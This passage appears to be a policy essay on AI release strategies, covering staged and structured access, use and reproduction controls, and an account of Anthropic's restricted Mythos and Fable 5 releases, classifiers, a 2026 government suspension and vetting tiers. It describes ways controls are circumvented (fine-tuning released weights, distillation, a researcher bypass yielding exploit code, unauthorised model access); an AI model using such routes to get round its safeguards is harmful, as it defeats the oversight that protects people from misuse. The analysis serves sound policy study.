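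Accessibility affects risk as well as benefit. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk based on the paper, Solaiman (2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025. He had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and she attributes his use of it to its easy interface rather than to the model. Conversely, a model that is expensive to run is inaccessible to some malicious users as well as to many researchers.

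Developers should be careful about relying on that expense, because once the weights are public, other people can compress the model, host it cheaply or build an interface for it. DeepSeek itself trained smaller models to imitate its reasoning model R1, including one that runs on a personal computer. Solaiman also said that her 2023 scale did not account for how widely people would build smaller open-weight models into other products.

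The revised framework is better for describing a release than for deciding on one, because Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks for each factor but give no way to weigh them. They also acknowledge that their three categories overlap. As an example of licences that vary with model size, they cite Alibaba, which gave its smaller Qwen2 models permissive licences and the larger ones more restrictive terms. Solaiman and colleagues call these licences "staged", but the terms differ between models rather than over time.

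### Using the scale to argue against open release

Seger and colleagues use the intermediate options to argue that some highly capable models should not be open source, "at least not initially". They accept that publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix faults. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers for advanced AI, because models can be fine-tuned to do harm, copies can remain unpatched, and faults take a lot of work to find and often have no simple fix.

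They acknowledge the benefits of openness, which they group as outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI, but propose seeking them in other ways. Researchers and auditors could get special access to a model, a developer could release it in stages, and the public could have a say in decisions about AI through democratic oversight. They concede that these methods have shortcomings. For example, an auditor depends on the developer's goodwill for access, whereas anyone can examine a downloaded model without asking.

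The words "at least not initially" make this an argument for delay, because Seger and colleagues think a model too risky to publish today could become safe to publish as society's defences and safety methods improve. Like OpenAI's case for staging GPT-2, this assumes no one else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. They foresaw that developers might not comply voluntarily and recommended that governments use liability law, licensing or fines. But national rules do not bind every developer. A US licensing requirement for American labs, for example, would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in China.

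## Structured access

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers stops users from passing on the weights and can decide what each user may do with the model. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, built a general theory of release on this control over use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop the user from getting around them by altering or rebuilding the system.

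### Software as information and as a tool

Structured access lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives people both the tool and the information. They can run the model on a suitable computer to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics, and they can also inspect, copy and share the weights.

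Structured access lies between publishing the weights and giving no access. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the argument, Shevlane points out that both extremes carry risks. Anyone can misuse a published model, but people outside the company can't help make a model safe if they can't study it.

Structured access is usually provided through an API, but it can take other forms as long as the model runs on hardware the users do not possess. DeepMind, for example, gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the structure of COVID-19 proteins without building them an interface. An API with no limits on use would not count as structured access.

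Structured access can also go beyond sending requests and reading answers. A developer could fine-tune the model for a user after vetting the proposed change. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, could upload an analysis program for the developer to run and get back only the results. Vetted researchers could have special logins with deeper access, or study copies of the model saved earlier in its training. Shevlane leaves open how much a developer can reveal before somebody could rebuild the model.

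### Use controls and what protects them

Use controls govern who can use a system, for what and how. Some are part of the software. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data. Others are procedures. The same developer could leave the model as it is, vet its users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis.

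Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system or building their own version of it. Use controls fail without them. If the developer in this example published the model's weights, a user could fine-tune it on medical text and restore the missing ability. If the developer published the training code and data, someone with enough computing power could retrain the model with the medical text included. In either case, anyone with a copy could offer it to people the developer had not vetted.

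Even if a developer keeps the files secret, a user can train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. Limiting the number of requests slows this down. Access controls also cannot prevent another group from training a comparable model independently, as the two Brown students did with GPT-2.

### Why withholding pieces of a model is not enough

Most discussion of publication in AI had focused on which information a developer should share and which it should withhold, an approach Shevlane calls selective disclosure. This works for facts, as when a hospital releases one part of a medical record and keeps the rest private. It works badly for knowledge of how to do something, because people can use the same knowledge for good or bad ends. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" where users know enough for only the good uses, because people know either too little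 to use the technology or enough to use it as they like.

Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could still generate anything the model was capable of producing, including offensive text. Perhaps people who take that trouble are more responsible on average, but Shevlane considers this a very imprecise way to control use.

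Selective disclosure is also as hard to reverse or contain as any release of weights.

Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category. The smaller versions that OpenAI published first were worse at writing convincing fake news, but also at everything else, so limiting the model's size restricted harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Users could also freely modify the versions they had downloaded. OpenAI's secure interface for its research partners comes much closer to the definition, but it was a small part of the release.

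### Local copies and the cloud

A developer can in principle apply structured access to a copy of the model on the user's own computer, but most of the controls work better when the model runs on remote servers (the cloud).

| Control | Copy on the user's computer | Model in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the software | Possible, but the user can try to remove them | Possible, and the user has no copy to alter |
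| Vetting | Before handing over the copy, or through licence keys | At every login |
| Monitoring | The developer cannot see how people use the model | The developer can check requests and block accounts |
| Changing the rules later | Difficult | Immediate |
| Fine-tuning | Hard to prevent | The developer can vet each change |

Researchers have tried to make local copies resist tampering. One method adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but ruin it if anyone alters them. Another makes the model work well only with a secret key, which can be stored in protected hardware. Shevlane calls local control an uphill struggle, but some products need it because, like self-driving cars, they cannot depend on an internet connection.

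OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, was his main early example of the cloud approach. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged some case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor requests and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

OpenAI also wanted outside developers to build narrow products. A company could build a mathematics chatbot by placing each user's question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about politics. GPT-3 would then tend to continue the pattern, and OpenAI could see from the requests whether the company later widened the chatbot's scope. OpenAI was keen to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots. It released its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

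### The objection about power

The history of that rule illustrates the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in AI developers. They decide who gets which abilities, may have a commercial interest in the decision, and may not be accountable to anyone. Shevlane accepts that commercial motives partly explain the GPT-3 arrangement. He proposes that wider rules should govern developers' decisions, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children, and he doubts that publishing models would distribute power better.

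His first reason for doubt draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. Open release therefore "democratises" AI in the sense of letting many people use it, but makes it harder for people to decide together how the technology is used, because no collective decision can bind those who already have a copy.

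The other reason is that wide access may favour people who are already powerful. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but police officers get the most use from them because the law lets them make arrests. Similarly, an employee with access to AI surveillance tools has no authority to use them on the boss. A developer that controls access could refuse to serve a government that wants AI for political repression.

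Both points weaken the case for open release more than they strengthen the case for control by developers. A company that could refuse to serve a repressive government could also choose to serve it for money. Shevlane says that developers could hand decisions to an outside body, but structured access doesn't require them to. Besides freedom, people with a downloaded copy gain what Hohfeld called "immunity", or protection from another's power, because nobody can cut them off. Shevlane's reply leaves this out. The value of immunity became clear in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to a model three days after its launch.

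### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. It did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the aim was to give defenders a head start, and the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

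By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

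These results are more concrete than anything the delay of GPT-2 produced. But 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not repaired, and Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's restricted release "fear-based marketing", much as critics had accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 in 2019. A month later, OpenAI gave its own cyber model only to vetted users (Machine Herald, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Particle News also reported that independent researchers had reproduced some of Mythos's findings with smaller, cheaper models. This counts as evidence against the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, although confirming a flaw when one knows roughly where to look may be easier than discovering it.

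In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a different accusation. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), the critic Nathan Calvin had charged that Anthropic only wanted to build superintelligence before anyone else. Amodei replied with nine examples of business the company had given up for safety, including the delay of Mythos. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports him saying that the company held Mythos back for four months. 新智元 dates the delay from February, when Anthropic had trained the model, to June, and adds his argument that it gave firms time to strengthen their systems. Glasswing covers only about the last two of those months. Amodei was not answering Altman, but the delay is also some evidence against the charge of hype, because giving up sales of a leading model is an expensive way to get publicity.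 What the partners found is also better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in February 2019.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards on cyber security.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. When they detect a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Another classifier looks for attempts at distillation, so the release included controls on reproducing the model as well as on using it.

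A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. The release became possible partly because the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones, and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

Structured access has a milder form of Shevlane's problem of the missing sweet spot. A developer that controls the tool can judge each request separately, which it cannot do with published weights. But a defender and an attacker may both ask the model to find flaws in the same program, and no classifier can distinguish them by the request alone. The developer can block both, as with Fable 5, or find out who is asking, as with Mythos 5. Checking who is asking also has limits. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI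 Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* lists a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview.

### The interruption in June

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

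The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company would comply but that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

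Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release.

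The episode supports Shevlane's claim that a developer can withdraw or repair a hosted model, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2. It also supports his critics, because defenders who had done nothing wrong lost access to the tool along with everyone else.

### From chosen partners to applications

Glasswing depended on Anthropic selecting its partners. Over the following months the company moved towards trusted access programmes, to which people can apply.

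In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Business customers could have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards an attack. The mathematics chatbot relied on the same idea, but its model was far less dangerous.

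Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access in October, all including Mythos 5.1, the next version. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) summarises the terms:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access covers simulated attacks on systems, and only organisations can get it.
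- Specialized Access is the third tier.

Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. The new programme also absorbed Glasswing. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program lifts only the biology restrictions for vetted researchers.

Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened restrictions on the public version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users could now use it to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. The same announcement limited Mythos 5.1, the version meant for defenders, to US organisations for the time being, so a hospital abroad could not get it.

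Monitoring reduces privacy. From June, Anthropic kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days to study attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. After customers complained, it developed a system that runs the safety checks on data held in the customer's own storage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, 30 days remains the default for the newest Mythos model, but eligible members of the cyber programme who already had an exemption can keep it until the new system is ready.

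OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has a similar structure. *Claude Mythos vs GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes one tier for reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and another, with a more permissive model, for authorised attacks on systems. Both tiers require proof of identity. Even vetted users cannot get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI loosened restrictions on a model the public could already use, while Anthropic began with a private model and added restrictions for the public.

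In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. Vetted users could still have access during a pause on general release, so trusted access could become the only way to use the newest models for a time.

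### Who should decide

As access to the best models comes to depend more on vetting, it matters more who does the vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that talent, data and infrastructure used to determine which security firms were ahead, but the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm that fails to get access may lose customers to one that succeeds, and Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to that market.

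*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025) proposed a principle for such choices, called differential access, a year before Glasswing. Developers restrict access to cyber abilities more tightly as the risk rises, but give defenders priority at every level so that they can prepare before attackers get similar abilities. The paper's three approaches, from least to most restrictive, are promoting wide access, managing access, and denying access by default with exceptions for trusted defenders. Glasswing resembles the third. Developers applying the principle still have to decide who counts as a defender.

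Shevlane suggests moving that decision away from individual developers. One option is a shared platform that hosts many developers' models, with experts who apply the same standards to all of them. This would also help university laboratories that cannot afford to run such a service. A neutral third party could instead judge applications, or governments could set the tiers, specifying which abilities developers may offer, in what form and to whom.

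Having a regulator control access would address the complaint that companies choose their own customers, and rejected applicants could have a right of appeal. But the June order also came from a government, and Anthropic says it arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern. The order also sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether someone defends or attacks hospitals. A regulator would need published criteria and enough expertise to apply them independently. For now, the US government gets some of that expertise from Anthropic, the company it is checking, which has promised staff and computing power for the government's tests.
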